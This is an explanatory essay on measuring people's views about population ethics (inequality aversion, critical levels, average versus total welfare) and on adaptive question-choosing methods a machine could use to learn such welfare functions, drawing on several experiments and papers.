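Only questions that change population size can identify β and τ. If two outcomes have the same N, N^β multiplies both by the same positive number and τ subtracts the same amount from both, so the outcome with the higher h has the higher W whatever β and τ are. Allanson and Robson therefore estimated ε from the first ten scenarios, treating each slider position as the participant's best division of the budget plus a random error. They then held ε fixed and calculated the highest W that each participant could achieve with and without the second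 group in each of the last twelve scenarios. Finally, they estimated β and τ by fitting a logistic random utility model to the participants' decisions to tick the box.

Comparing 2 million people at a health of 60 with 5 million at 40 shows what β and τ do. Everyone within each population is equally healthy, so h is 60 for the first and 40 for the second, whatever the value of ε.

| β | τ | W for 2 million at 60 | W for 5 million at 40 | Better population |
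|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 2 × 60 = 120 | 5 × 40 = 200 | Larger |
| 0 | 0 | 60 | 40 | Smaller |
| 1 | 30 | 2 × 30 = 60 | 5 × 10 = 50 | Smaller |

Someone who picks the smaller population may care little about population size or may have a high critical level. If τ is 0, any β below about 0.44 explains the choice, and if β is 1, any τ above about 26.7 does. Separating the two explanations again takes further questions.

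### What the answers showed

Participants created the second group in 769 of 1,380 decisions. Six people never did so, 19 always did, and the rest decided case by case. They were more willing to create groups that were large or that gained a lot of health per unit of the budget.

The parameter estimates cover only 79 of the 115 participants. Allanson and Robson dropped anyone whose answers the fitted model explained no better than random choice, which removed 6 people because of their slider positions and 30 because of their decisions about the second group. Those who remained were more averse to inequality than all those excluded, including the people who failed the tutorial. They were also more likely to favour average welfare and less likely to have a critical level of zero. Some of the excluded people may have been confused or careless, but others may have had a consistent view that the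 formula could not describe.

Of the 79 participants, 63.3 per cent had a β of 1, 21.5 per cent had a β of 0, and the rest were in between. A positive critical level fitted 54.4 per cent, with an average of 19.4 among them. The most common combination, at 39.2 per cent, was a β of 1 with a critical level of zero. The median ε was 31.1, and only one participant had an ε below 1. The peer-reviewed version, *Experimental estimation of preferences on population health ethics* (2026), also reports the 39.2 per cent figure and near-universal aversion to inequality.

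An ε of 31.1 is extreme. If half the population is at 40 and half at 80, h is about 41, so a participant with this ε would accept a drop in average health from 60 to 41 in return for equality. But the sliders could not measure such high values precisely. In the scenario with two groups of 3 million, a participant with an ε of 31.1 would give the first group 19 units, and one with an infinite ε would give it 18. The median size of the random error in the fitted model was 7.7 per cent of the budget, or about 7 units. The experiment could therefore establish that most people nearly equalised health, but it could hardly distinguish an ε of 31 from one of 300.

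The direction of the result is much more certain than the number. When one group gained four times as much health per unit as the other, the less productive group received at least 80 per cent of the budget in more than half of the rounds. An 80 per cent share makes the groups equally healthy when they start level. Someone with an ε of 1 would have given the less productive group only 30 of the 90 units in the example.

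### How the formula limits the findings

The figure of 54.4 per cent of participants with a positive critical level needs correcting. When β is 0, W is h − τ, so τ cancels out of every comparison and cannot be estimated from the answers. But 20.3 per cent of the participants had a β of 0 and were counted as having a positive critical level. Without them, the answers support a positive critical level for 34.2 per cent of all 79 participants.

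Setting β to 1 and τ to 0 also doesn't give the total view as philosophers understand it. Suppose 2 million people have a health of 60, and another 2 million could exist at 20 without affecting them. Adding the second group would raise total health from 120 to 160. But with an ε of 31.1, h would fall from 60 to about 20.5, and W from 120 to 82. Strong aversion to inequality therefore makes adding people in poor health count as a loss, even when the critical level is zero.

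This may help to explain a conflict within the results. After the experiment, participants stated the minimum health a person would need for them to bring that person into existence. The average answer was 48, and only about 4 per cent answered below 10. But the fitted model assigned a critical level of exactly zero to 45.6 per cent of participants. Among the 79, the stated and fitted levels were hardly related. Allanson and Robson take the gap between the two as a sign that a precise critical level is hard to pin down. Part of the gap could arise because ε had already accounted for participants' reluctance to create unhealthy people, which left little for τ to explain.

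Another difficulty is that zero on the health scale means the worst health imaginable, not a neutral life. A participant who held the total view and placed the neutral life at 20 would therefore appear to have a critical level of 20.

The three parameters also cannot represent some views. The reported values of β all lie between 0 and 1, and none of the reported values of τ is negative, so they cannot represent the view that existence is valuable in itself, whatever a person's health. The formula does not distinguish between people who already exist and people who might, so a participant who thinks existing people have a stronger claim on the budget can only appear as someone with a low β or a high τ.

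Researchers can also use a fitted formula to predict answers to questions they never asked participants. Allanson and Robson used each person's fitted function to predict a vote on four policies. One gave four people health levels of 40, 60, 50 and 10, and another left out the fourth person. The first had the highest total health of the four policies but received no predicted votes, while the second received 92.4 per cent. To test the repugnant conclusion, they then added people with a health of 1 to the four-person population, with no limit on the number. For 53.2 per cent of participants, no number of added people made this the best option.

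That percentage follows almost entirely from the formula. If β is above 0 and τ is below 1, W grows without limit as people at a health of 1 are added, so the crowded population must have the higher W once it is large enough. Someone whose choices involving a few million people fit a τ of 0 would count as accepting the repugnant conclusion, even if they would have rejected it when asked. Caviola and colleagues asked people questions of this kind directly.

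### Why estimates of inequality aversion differ

Two recent British studies estimated aversion to inequality in life satisfaction, which people report on a scale from 0 to 10. Both found much less aversion than Allanson and Robson did, and their estimates also differ from each other.

Cooper, Fredrich and colleagues (2025), in *Individual utilities of life satisfaction reveal inequality aversion unrelated to political alignment*, gave 300 adults a series of gambles. The outcomes were five life situations that described a person's work, relationships and fitness. Participants typically rated these situations at 10, 8, 6, 4 and 2. In the societal gambles, participants chose between a policy that put everyone in one situation and a policy that put some people in a better situation and the rest in a worse one. The share in the worse situation started at a half and fell to a fifth, a tenth, a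 hundredth and eventually a millionth, until the participant accepted the second policy.

Suppose a participant compares everyone at 4 with a mixture of people at 6 and 2. They reject the mixture when a fifth of people would end up at 2 but accept it when a tenth would. Cooper and colleagues place the point of indifference between the two, at about 14 per cent. Avoiding the fall from 4 to 2 must then be worth about 6.1 times (0.86/0.14) as much as the rise from 4 to 6, a ratio the researchers call λ. Averaged over the gambles that did not involve death, the median λ was 4.0 for society and 2.2 for the participant's own life, and neither was related to political views.

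They also fitted a logistic random utility model to each person's eight gambles about their own life. By a common standard, the model fitted 53 per cent of participants well. The societal figures come from a simpler calculation, because four gambles per person were too few to fit the model.

Layard and Oparina (2026), in *What is the public's social welfare function?*, asked 2,068 adults to state the weights directly. They set the value of raising someone's life satisfaction from 2 to 3 at 100 units, then asked how many units each further one-point gain was worth, up to the move from 9 to 10. The median answer was 83 for the move from 3 to 4 and fell to 49 for the move from 9 to 10. They fitted a formula in which the value of a one-point gain is proportional to U^(−α), where U is the person's life satisfaction, and found an α of 0.48. α plays the same role as Allanson and Robson's ε.

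The three results can be compared using a person trade-off, which is the number of people who would have to move from 8 to 10 to be as good as one person moving from 2 to 4. The median answers in Layard and Oparina's survey imply fewer than two. With λ at 4, each two-point step is worth a quarter of the one below it, so the number is 4 × 4 × 4 = 64. Layard and Oparina report that other ways of combining Cooper and colleagues' data reduce this to about 8. For the equivalent changes in health, an ε of 31.1 would require more than a billion billion people to move from 80 to 100 to match one person moving from 20 to 40.

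The form of the question probably explains much of the difference. Layard and Oparina point to the same pattern in research on income. When people decide whether to take money from someone richer and give part of it to someone poorer, α usually comes out between 0.1 and 0.5. When they compare whole societies with different averages and levels of inequality, it comes out between 1 and more than 3. People can see who ends up worst off when they look at a whole distribution, but not when they weigh one-point gains without seeing the final result. Allanson and Robson's participants saw two bars, which they could make level with a slider.

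The response scale also limited the values of α that Layard and Oparina could find. The sliders ran from 0 to 100, so someone with an α above about 3 would have had to value the last step at less than 1 unit. Confusion lowered the estimate further. The 21 per cent of respondents who said the questions made no sense at all tended to give every step the same value, so their α was −0.10. Among the 27 per cent who said the questions made complete sense, α was 0.61. Even so, someone with an α of 0.61 would give the more productive group 89 of the 90 units in Allanson and Robson's example, where most participants came close to equalising health.

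Cooper and colleagues' estimates may be too high for a different reason. People tend to overweight small probabilities, and if someone treats a one-in-a-million chance as one in 500, their refusal of the gamble is weaker evidence that they dislike inequality. To test how much this could matter, Cooper and colleagues calculated the level of life satisfaction that, if everyone had it, would be as good as the actual British distribution, which has an average of 7.45. Their four versions of this figure were 0.46 to 1.76 points below the average. Correcting for overweighting, based on earlier research, reduced the gap to between 0.30 and 0.74 points.

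Researchers cannot use a statistical test to decide whether to make that correction. A machine that copies the extra caution will give up too much welfare to avoid remote risks if the caution is a bias. But if the caution is part of what people value, removing it will lead the machine to take risks that they reject. Cooper and colleagues recommend that no system that needs such utilities operate without human supervision, "certainly not at the present time, and perhaps never".

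## How a machine chooses which question to ask next

Allanson and Robson's participants took about half an hour to complete 22 scenarios, and few people would sit through hundreds. The machine would also learn very little from many possible questions because it could predict the answers. Someone who has just said that 5 million people at welfare 5 are worse than 2 million at welfare 10 will almost certainly say that 5 million at welfare 4 are worse too.

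Adaptive elicitation, which machine learning researchers call active learning, chooses each question based on the answers so far. The machine starts with a probability for each candidate utility function. It estimates how much the answer to each possible question is likely to help, asks the most helpful question, and uses the answer to update the probabilities. It stops when no remaining question is worth the respondent's effort.

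### A worked example

Suppose a machine must decide whether to back a growth policy that would replace a population of 10 million at welfare 8 with one of 20 million at welfare 6. It doesn't know which of three welfare functions the respondent holds, but earlier surveys suggest the total view is twice as common as either of the others. It can ask whether a world of 5 million people at welfare 5 is better than one of 2 million at welfare 10 (the two-worlds question), or whether adding 1 million people at welfare 5 would improve the world of 2 million (the addition question).

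| Welfare function | Starting probability | Growth policy | Two-worlds question | Addition question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total view | 0.50 | For (80 to 120) | Yes | Yes |
| Average view | 0.25 | Against (8 to 6) | No | No |
| Critical level of 3 | 0.25 | For (50 to 60) | No | Yes |

For simplicity, assume that respondents answer wrongly 10 per cent of the time, however close the options are. A right decision about the policy scores 1 and a wrong one scores 0. If it asks no questions, the machine should back the policy, which has a 0.75 chance of being right.

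To update on an answer, the machine multiplies each utility function's probability by the chance that someone who held that function would give that answer, then rescales the results to sum to 1. The chance that the policy is right rises to 0.95 if the respondent answers yes to the two-worlds question and falls to 0.55 if they answer no. The machine should still back the policy in either case, so the question has no value for this decision.

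The answer to the addition question can change the machine's decision. A yes, which has a probability of 0.70, raises the chance that the policy is right to 0.964. After a no, the average view has a probability of 0.75, so the machine should reject the policy. The overall chance of a right decision is 0.70 × 0.964 + 0.30 × 0.75 = 0.90, which is 0.15 higher than without the question. This gain is the question's value of information. If the time and effort of asking each question count as a loss of 0.05, this one is worth asking.

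The machine can stop if the answer is yes. It still can't tell the total view (64 per cent) from the critical level (32 per cent), but both favour the policy, and one more answer to either kind of question would not reverse the decision. If the answer is no, a similar question with different numbers would again be worth 0.15, so the machine should ask it.

The result is different if the goal is to learn the welfare function itself. The usual score is then expected information gain, which *Amortising Bayesian Experimental Design for Sequential Information Gathering in LLMs* (2026) traces to a 1956 paper by the statistician Dennis Lindley:

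information gain = H(answer) − average H(answer, given the function)

H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty that equals 1 bit for a fair coin toss. The two possible answers to the two-worlds question are equally likely, so its answer also has an entropy of 1 bit. The 10 per cent error rate accounts for 0.47 bits of that, which leaves a gain of 0.53 bits. The addition question gains 0.41 bits. The two-worlds question therefore distinguishes better between the three functions, even though it is useless for deciding on the policy. This is a reason to ask it when the welfare function will be used for decisions nobody has yet specified.

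The second term of the formula matters because an unpredictable answer is not always informative. Choudhury, Williamson and colleagues (2025), in *BED-LLM*, give the example of asking about someone's favourite ice cream to learn their taste in films. A population question that confuses everyone has the same problem, because the answers vary for reasons unrelated to people's values.

Counting decisions as right or wrong also hid the need for a common scale for the candidate functions, and the respondent's answers don't supply one. The policy would add 40 million points on the total view and subtract 2 on the average view, so averaging the raw scores would let the total view determine the result even if that view were very improbable.

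### From one question to a plan

Chajewska, Koller and Parr (2000), in *Making Rational Decisions using Adaptive Utility Elicitation*, applied value of information to prenatal testing, where the best choice depends on how a woman feels about miscarriage and about having a child with Down's syndrome. Their model had 108 possible outcomes. Their program chose the outcome and odds with the highest value of information, asked one yes-or-no question about them, and then chose again, whereas standard gambles usually find the point of indifference for one outcome at a time.

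A test of the program used the recorded utilities of 51 pregnant women, some to estimate the starting probabilities and the rest to supply the answers. The program stopped asking questions when the expected loss from acting on its current estimates fell below a threshold. With a loose threshold it needed an average of 2.3 to 3.9 questions, depending on the woman's age, and with a strict one 5.9 to 9.0. The average loss was at most 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1, though in one case under the loose threshold it was 0.28. The questions tended to be easy to answer, because the odds they offered were usually far from the woman's point of indifference.

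The program needed few questions because it only had to advise on one medical problem. A machine that will use the same welfare function for many decisions has to learn more of it.

Chajewska and colleagues scored each question as if it were the last. *A POMDP Formulation of Preference Elicitation Problems* (Boutilier, 2002) shows how this can go wrong. In its example, six outcomes form a ring, and the user loves two neighbouring ones (utility about 0.95) and dislikes the other four (about 0.05). The system can choose a gamble between any two neighbours or a safe seventh outcome worth about 0.75. If it learns that the user loves one particular outcome, the other favourite could still be on either side, so the best gamble is worth only 0.725. No single answer can make a gamble better than the safe option, so a system that looks one question ahead asks nothing. But two or three correct answers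 identify the pair and raise the value to 0.95, while each question lowers utility by only 0.02.

Boutilier therefore treated elicitation as a sequential decision problem in which the user's utility function is hidden and the system plans a series of questions. Population surveys need this kind of planning because asking which lives a respondent considers neutral may not change any decision by itself, but the machine can't interpret later answers without it. Such plans are hard to compute, however, and Boutilier's approximations sometimes made the system loop or ask nonsensical questions.

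In later work, Wang and Boutilier chose questions to reduce minimax regret. The system finds the largest loss each decision could cause under any utility function it has not ruled out. It then looks for questions that reduce the smallest of these losses. This method doesn't require starting probabilities, which helps with population questions, where a researcher may have little basis for choosing them.

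### Inventing the situations to ask about

So far the machine has chosen from questions of a fixed form. In *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (Reddy, Dragan and colleagues, 2019), it also invents the situations. The paper's example is a runaway train. Someone who wants to minimise deaths and someone who refuses to cause a death agree on whether to divert the train if the other track is empty or has more people on it than the current one. The machine can tell them apart only by inventing a case where the other track has people on it, but fewer than the current one.

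ReQueST trains several neural networks to predict the user's judgements and looks for imaginary behaviour on which they disagree. It also generates behaviour that the networks score very highly or very badly, and behaviour unlike anything the user has judged. The high-scoring examples can expose mistakes that an agent would otherwise exploit. The equivalent for populations would be to show each respondent the world that their fitted welfare function ranks highest. If the function has a critical level of zero, that might be the crowded world of the repugnant conclusion, and the respondent could reject it before a machine acted on the function.

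Reddy and colleagues tested the method with simulated users. In a navigation task, it learned to recognise every unsafe position without the agent visiting any, and the resulting agent never entered the trap. Agents trained only on behaviour from the training environment failed 75 per cent of the time. The most informative situations were not always the best to ask about. Strange examples helped in the navigation task, but realistic ones worked better in a car-racing game. Reddy and colleagues warn that people may be unable to judge behaviour with very long-term consequences, such as managing a public transport system.

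Rahtz, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback*, repeated the approach with paid contractors instead of simulated users. The agent had to collect apples in a three-dimensional world without, for example, falling off a cliff. Building the simulator took 160 hours of human exploration, but training the reward model took only 10 hours of judgements, and the agent behaved unsafely 3 to 20 times less often during training than a conventionally trained one. The experiment shows that human judgements can be accurate enough to train on. However, the researchers had told the contractors how to score the clips, mainly by distance to the nearest apple, so it doesn't test whether the method can discover values that people disagree about.

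### Language models as questioners

A language model can write questions on any subject but is not necessarily good at choosing between them, so Choudhury and colleagues use a separate calculation to choose. The model generates possible answers and questions, and estimates how someone would reply to each question if a given answer were true. The calculation then picks the question with the highest expected information gain.

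The researchers tested this on the game of 20 Questions, with a language model also playing the person who answers. GPT-4o, a 2024 model, identified 45 of 100 animals when it made up its own questions, 70 when it chose from the suggested questions by its own judgement, and 93 with the full method, which uses the calculation to choose. The researchers also had to discard many of the model's guesses because those guesses contradicted earlier replies.

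The improvement was smaller when the model had five questions to learn the film tastes of 200 simulated users. Choosing the questions whose answers were hardest to predict worked no better than letting the model make up its own. Moral views are probably more like film tastes than animals, since there is no short list of possible answers and people's replies are less clear-cut.

Researchers have also trained language models to imitate a Bayesian questioner, so that the models don't have to do the Bayesian calculation during the conversation. In *Learning What to Ask and What to Believe* (2026), this skill did not transfer to tasks excluded from training. A model that has learned to ask good questions about products may therefore ask poor ones about populations.

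### When respondents don't fit the assumptions

All these methods use earlier answers to choose later questions, so a misleading answer can do more damage than it would in a fixed survey. Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2024), in *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation*, measured the damage in simulations. Each simulated respondent compared pairs of cases described by 3 to 15 features, such as a kidney patient's age and number of dependants, and answered between 5 and 50 questions. Keswani and colleagues compared two active methods with random questions by testing how well the fitted model predicted 1,000 new answers. One active method chose the comparison that was closest under the current model, and the other was Bayesian and maximised information gain.

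When respondents had stable preferences, made no errors and used the kind of formula the model assumed, both active methods beat random questions in every case. Keswani and colleagues then broke these assumptions one at a time.

In the first test, respondents changed their preferences partway through. With five features, the Bayesian method usually recovered and was outperforming random questions within about 20 more answers. With ten features and a large change after 20 or 30 questions, both active methods did no better than random questions and sometimes did worse, because they were still choosing questions based on the respondent's old preferences.

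Next, they gave respondents a decision process that the model could not represent. Some used if-then rules while the model assumed a weighted sum, and others relied on features that the model didn't include. Active learning helped less as the mismatch grew, and with if-then rules and few features it sometimes did worse than choosing questions at random.

The Bayesian method kept its advantage when respondents had fixed values but made errors in answering, even large ones. Active learning had almost no advantage when respondents' weights varied from one question to the next.

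Population questions have the advantage that they can involve as few as two features, population size and welfare. But if respondents form their views as they go, their early answers will be the least reliable. Keswani and colleagues suggest ignoring some early answers or giving them less weight. The method that seeks out close comparisons has a further problem, because *Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025) found that real participants changed their answers more often when the choice was hard.

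Respondents may also be unable to decide. Flanigan and Si (2026), in *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, simulated people who were torn or indifferent but had to choose anyway. They did so by tossing a coin, following their most important priority or favouring the candidate most like themselves. The errors in the learned weights reached 14 to 24 per cent of the maximum possible. Decisions based on those weights lost at most 2.6 per cent of the available utility on average, but 17 to 39 per cent in the worst case. The worst case matters more for a machine that searches a huge range of possible worlds for the highest-scoring one. In the simulations, letting people say they were undecided could reduce the number of questions needed.

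The hardest assumption to check during questioning is that the right formula is among the candidates. *Bayesian Model Discovery with Language Models* (2026) scores each experiment by what it would reveal about both the type of formula and the values of its parameters. That would help a machine decide between the average view and a critical level while estimating the level. But the score only covers formulas on the list. If a respondent thinks existing people matter more than possible ones, the machine could spend the whole interview distinguishing between three views the respondent doesn't hold. One safeguard is to set aside some random questions and see whether the fitted function predicts the answers, as the heart transplant study did with ten questions.

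## What people say about the value of whole populations

A machine can only choose between the welfare functions on its list, so whoever writes the list needs to know roughly what people think about populations. Psychologists had hardly studied this before *Population ethical intuitions* (Caviola, Althaus and colleagues, 2022), which reported nine experiments with Americans recruited online and paid 35 to 45 cents each. The abstract gives a total of 5,776 participants, but the separate experiments add up to 4,776 recruited and 4,191 analysed.

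### How much happiness makes up for suffering

In one experiment with 474 participants, some imagined a world of 1,000 people, each either extremely happy, with feelings like falling in love, or extremely unhappy, with feelings like being tortured. They then said what percentage would have to be happy for the world to be "overall positive rather than negative", meaning that it would be better for it to exist than not. The average answer was 75.6 per cent. The other participants imagined that everyone was happy for part of the time and unhappy for the rest. On average, they said people would have to be happy 75.0 per cent of the time for the world to be positive overall.

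Participants may have given suffering more weight than an equal amount of happiness. Or they may have weighed the two equally but thought that the suffering of torture is more intense than the happiness of falling in love. A machine would have to treat these differently, because extra weight on suffering is a value for it to copy, whereas a belief about how intense an experience is could be mistaken, and better evidence could correct it.

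In the next experiment, 356 people saw a scale from −100 (the worst suffering imaginable) to +100 (the best bliss imaginable), with 0 as neutral and ±1 as very mild happiness or unhappiness. They answered the same question about populations in which the happy people were either mildly or extremely happy and the unhappy people were either mildly or extremely unhappy. The last column below shows the share at which happiness and suffering would cancel out if mild meant 1, extreme meant 100, and happiness and suffering counted equally.

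| Happy people | Unhappy people | Average share of happy people required | Share at which the sum is zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extremely happy | Extremely unhappy | 72% | 50% |
| Mildly happy | Extremely unhappy | 82% | 99% |
| Extremely happy | Mildly unhappy | 62% | 1% |
| Mildly happy | Mildly unhappy | 65% | 50% |

The average answer was above 50 per cent in every case, and higher when the suffering was extreme. But the answers changed far too little with intensity to match the scale, and participants seem mostly to have compared the number of happy people with the number suffering. If 82 per cent of people are at +1 and 18 per cent at −100, there is about 22 times as much suffering as happiness, yet by the average answer this world is just good enough to exist. If half are at +100 and half at −1, there is 100 times as much happiness as suffering, yet the world is not good enough. No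 fixed weight on suffering fits all four averages. Participants may have taken "mildly" to mean something stronger than 1, but even if it meant 20, having 17 per cent of people at +100 would be enough to balance the suffering of the rest.

In a further experiment, Caviola and colleagues tried to remove differences in intensity by telling 278 people that the happy and unhappy experiences were both mild and exactly equally intense, so that anyone who had an hour of each would consider the two hours neutral overall. The average share required fell to 61.8 per cent for a population, or about 1.6 happy people for every unhappy one, and to 60.4 per cent for a lifetime. Intensity therefore probably explains some but not all of the earlier result. A large group weighed happiness and unhappiness equally, with 37 per cent of participants answering either 50 or 51 per cent. The most common answer was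 51 per cent.

People may demand more happiness when they have to create a world than when they only judge one. In preliminary studies, Caviola and colleagues found that participants required a higher share of happy people before they would push a button to create a population. They also cite a pilot study by Rozin and Royzman, in which 14 people could press a button that gave one person a minute of intense pain and ten others a minute of equally intense pleasure. All 14 refused, and all but one said that no number of people feeling pleasure would be enough. Participants in most of the nine experiments judged which world was better, whereas a machine that acts on a welfare function would, like the person at the button, be bringing outcomes about.

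### Adding one person

Many moral philosophers find it intuitive that creating a happy person makes the world neither better nor worse. This view is called the intuition of neutrality. The asymmetry combines it with the claim that creating an unhappy person makes the world worse. If people held the asymmetry, a fitted welfare function would assign no value to new happy lives and negative value to new unhappy ones.

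Caviola and colleagues asked 157 people to imagine a million people at level 0 and say how much better or worse the world would be with one more person. On a scale from 1 (much worse) to 7 (much better), where 4 meant equally good, the average rating was 5.06 for a new person at +100 and 3.08 for one at −100. Ratings for a new person at 0 averaged 4.23, slightly but significantly above the midpoint.

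They then asked 369 other people about adding someone to either an empty world or a world of 10 billion people at level 0. The ratings for adding a happy person were 5.64 in the empty world and 4.74 in the populated one. For an unhappy person they were 2.38 and 3.14. Fewer than 2 per cent of participants chose the options of answering that the question made no sense or that they didn't know.

In both experiments, participants judged that adding a happy person improved the world about as much as adding an unhappy person worsened it. This contradicts the asymmetry, but it is also hard to reconcile with the earlier finding that it takes about 1.6 happy people to make up for one unhappy person. Caviola and colleagues suggest that people judge the state of a whole world differently from a change to it. A seven-point scale is also crude, and someone who thought suffering was 1.5 times as important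 as happiness could easily have moved their rating by the same number of points in each direction.

Bruers (2025), in *Evaluation 1 of "Population ethical intuitions"*, also finds these results apparently contradictory but explains them differently. He reviewed the paper for the Unjournal, which commissions public evaluations of research. According to Reinstein's summary of the reviews, Bruers proposed asking people what percentages would make a world negative overall. If people who require 62 per cent of a population to be happy before calling a world positive also require 62 per cent to be unhappy before calling it negative, they would be weighing happiness and suffering equally and treating everything in between as neither positive nor negative.

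Bruers is only weakly confident that people reject neutrality and the asymmetry, because he expects their judgements to depend on which populations they can choose from. For example, someone might say that adding a happy person improves the world when the only alternative is to leave the world as it is, but disagree if the same resources could make existing people happier. He suggests testing whether a preference for population A over population B survives when a population C becomes available. The experiments offered at most two worlds at a time, so they could not test this.

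### Whether to have a third child

In *The Asymmetry of Population Ethics*, economist Dean Spears (2019) tested the asymmetry with a more familiar decision. He described a happy couple with two children who were unsure whether to have another. Participants classified various facts as moral reasons for having the child, reasons against, or irrelevant. One fact was that the child would have "an especially good and happy life", and another was that its life would be bad and not worth living.

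Of 232 participants, 74.1 per cent considered both facts relevant, and 12.5 per cent counted only the bad life, as the asymmetry does. In a second version, with 186 people and a nine-point scale, the shares were 74.7 and 15.1 per cent. In the first version, the share who considered both facts relevant was 12 percentage points lower when the good life came first. This order effect appeared mainly among people who did badly on three arithmetic puzzles with tempting wrong answers. Spears takes this as a sign that some people are drawn to the asymmetry but reject it after thinking about it.

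In another of his surveys, each participant learned only which step the child's life would be at on a ladder from 0 (worst possible) to 10 (best possible). At higher steps, more people counted the child's quality of life as a reason to have the child. But Aaron (2022) points out in *Reply to Spears's 'The Asymmetry of Population Ethics'* that even at step 10 only about 47 per cent did so. Support could have been so much lower because the wording was different or because participants had no bad life to compare with the good one.

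Aaron's main complaint is that participants may have been thinking about more than the child's welfare. A happy child brings joy to parents and siblings, and some people have religious reasons for wanting large families. Spears had tried to rule out the influence of benefits to the family by telling half of 264 participants that everyone else would be equally well off either way, but Aaron notes that the text did not say the parents knew this. The added text made no detectable difference, though the sample was too small to rule out that benefits to the family explain up to about two-fifths of the effect of the child's quality of life.

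The answer options may also have inflated the result. One participant might suppose that the couple feared having a seriously ill child, and that news that the child would be happy would remove that fear. Another might think that the pain in every life counts against creating it, and that joy can cancel this pain without being a reason to create anyone. Neither thinks a happy life is in itself a reason to have a child, but "irrelevant" is clearly wrong on both views, so both participants would probably have chosen "in favour".

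Spears (2022) responds in *Reply to Aaron* that if isolating the asymmetry takes so much philosophy, it is hardly an intuition people have before they encounter the theory. He argues that support for it is partial whether the true figure is a quarter, a half or three-quarters. That is a fair answer to philosophers who rest their case on the asymmetry being widely shared. It helps less with fitting a welfare function, where the share matters because people who hold the asymmetry give new happy lives a value of zero and others don't. Caviola and colleagues' experiment offers better evidence on the point about families, because participants still gave a new happy person 5.64 in an empty world, where there were no parents or siblings.

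### Average or total welfare

When two populations have the same welfare per person, the average view ranks them equally, while the total view favours the larger one if its people are happy and the smaller one if they are unhappy. Caviola and colleagues had 789 people choose between civilisations that differed only in size. About half of the participants considered happy civilisations and the rest considered unhappy ones, and then everyone considered neutral ones. Ratings above 4 indicated a preference for the larger civilisation.

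| Lives in both civilisations | 1,000 or 10,000 people | 1 million or 10 million | 1 billion or 10 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Happy | 5.12 | 4.33 | 3.71 |
| Neutral | 4.65 | 3.98 | 3.48 |
| Unhappy | 3.04 | 2.56 | 2.32 |

The average view implies a 4 everywhere, so participants were not simply following it. They were not following the total view either, because they preferred 1 billion happy people to 10 billion. The median ideal size was 1.5 million people for a happy civilisation and 100 for an unhappy one, though the total view implies zero for the unhappy one. Caviola and colleagues could not explain this, but suggest that people may want humanity to continue for its own sake.

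Overcrowding may explain some of the resistance to huge populations. The instructions ruled out overpopulation and shortages and gave each civilisation several Earth-like planets, and the researchers excluded people who said they had not assumed this. Some participants still mentioned crowding in their comments, and Caviola and colleagues accept that it may have influenced the answers. Ratings of the neutral civilisations also fall almost as steeply as those of the happy ones, which supports this explanation. Much of the resistance therefore seems to have little to do with the value of happy lives. An AI that learned this resistance as a value and also predicted how crowding would lower welfare would count crowding twice.

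Spears (2017), in *Making people happy or making happy people*, found a similar mixture of views. Many of his participants, though not all, could prefer a larger population living good lives if average well-being fell little or not at all. Caviola and colleagues report the figures for one of his questions, which compared 10 billion people with "many more". When the lives were excellent, 46 per cent considered the larger population better, and when they were good, 35 per cent did. When the lives were bad, 69 per cent considered the smaller population better. Here too, participants commented on overpopulation.

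To isolate the effect of the average, Caviola and colleagues asked 825 people to choose between populations with equal totals, such as 4,000 people at +60 and 6,000 at +40. Participants strongly preferred the smaller population, with a rating of 2.28, where 4 meant no preference. When the levels were −60 and −40, they preferred the larger population about as strongly. A positive critical level could explain the first preference but not the second, because it subtracts a fixed amount from the total for each person and so favours the smaller population in both cases.

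Only 47 per cent of these participants correctly said that the totals were equal, and about 30 per cent could calculate them. Those who got everything right showed the same preference for higher averages, so bad arithmetic alone does not explain it.

In another experiment, the average and total views favoured different populations. The 461 participants chose between 1,000 people at +100 and a larger population at a lower level, or the same with negative numbers. The researchers told some participants to follow their gut reaction and others to "think long and hard". These are the average ratings for the happy populations, where lower numbers favour the 1,000 people.

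| Larger population | Its total, as a multiple of the smaller one's | Gut reaction | Reflection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 at +90 | 90 | 4.79 | 5.04 |
| 100,000 at +70 | 70 | 3.51 | 4.21 |
| 100,000 at +50 | 50 | 2.71 | 3.28 |
| 1 million at +50 | 500 | 2.87 | 3.49 |
| 1 billion at +50 | 500,000 | 2.91 | 3.55 |

Participants would accept a drop from 100 to 90 to have many more people, but most rejected a drop to 50 even when the total was 500,000 times higher. None of the larger populations had lives barely worth living, so the study did not test the repugnant conclusion. Caviola and colleagues think people would probably reject that too.

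Reflection moved people towards the total view in both the happy and unhappy versions. The researchers suspect that this is partly because the average was shown on the screen, while people had to multiply to get the total. They warn that reflection might not favour totals where totals are easier to see. Of the 622 people recruited, 159 misunderstood level 0 on the scale, and 96 of those thought it meant extreme unhappiness. The researchers excluded everyone who misunderstood it, though including them did not change the pattern.

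### Adding suffering people to a miserable world

The average view notoriously implies that a world where everyone is suffering terribly gets better if we add people who suffer slightly less, because they raise the average. Caviola and colleagues tested whether people accept this. About half of their 482 participants compared 1,000 people at −100 with a population of 1,000 people at −100 and another 1,000 at −10, −50 or −90. The rest saw the same questions with positive numbers.

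On average, participants judged the larger unhappy population to be better in all three cases, even when the additional people were at −90. They preferred not to add people at +10. They also preferred not to add people at +50, unless they had been told to reflect. At +90 they were close to neutral or slightly in favour.

Reflection helped less than the paper's abstract suggests. On a scale from 1 (the average view) to 7 (the total view), it moved answers about happy populations from 3.33 to 3.91. Answers about unhappy populations moved from 2.73 to 3.03, which was not statistically significant, and participants who reflected still favoured the world with more suffering people. The two shifts did not differ significantly, so reflection may work equally well for both kinds of population.

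When asked directly, participants in the unhappy condition gave the opposite answer, saying it was bad for new unhappy people to come into existence even if they suffered less than the current average. Of these participants, 35 per cent said this after favouring the higher average in the comparisons. Caviola and colleagues point out that the comparisons showed two complete populations side by side and did not describe anyone being added. Participants may have judged each population as a whole, much as they would judge the good and bad parts of a single life together.

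The Unjournal's anonymous second reviewer worries that people gave such answers only because the researchers forced them into a utilitarian framework. Participants had to accept, for example, that lives at negative levels are not worth living, and the researchers dropped 67 people who did not. Dropping them makes the remaining answers easier to interpret but removes people who may have had good reasons to object. The results were similar when the researchers included them, which answers part of the worry but does not show that participants who accepted the premises would have thought in those terms unprompted.

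### A welfare function that fits these answers

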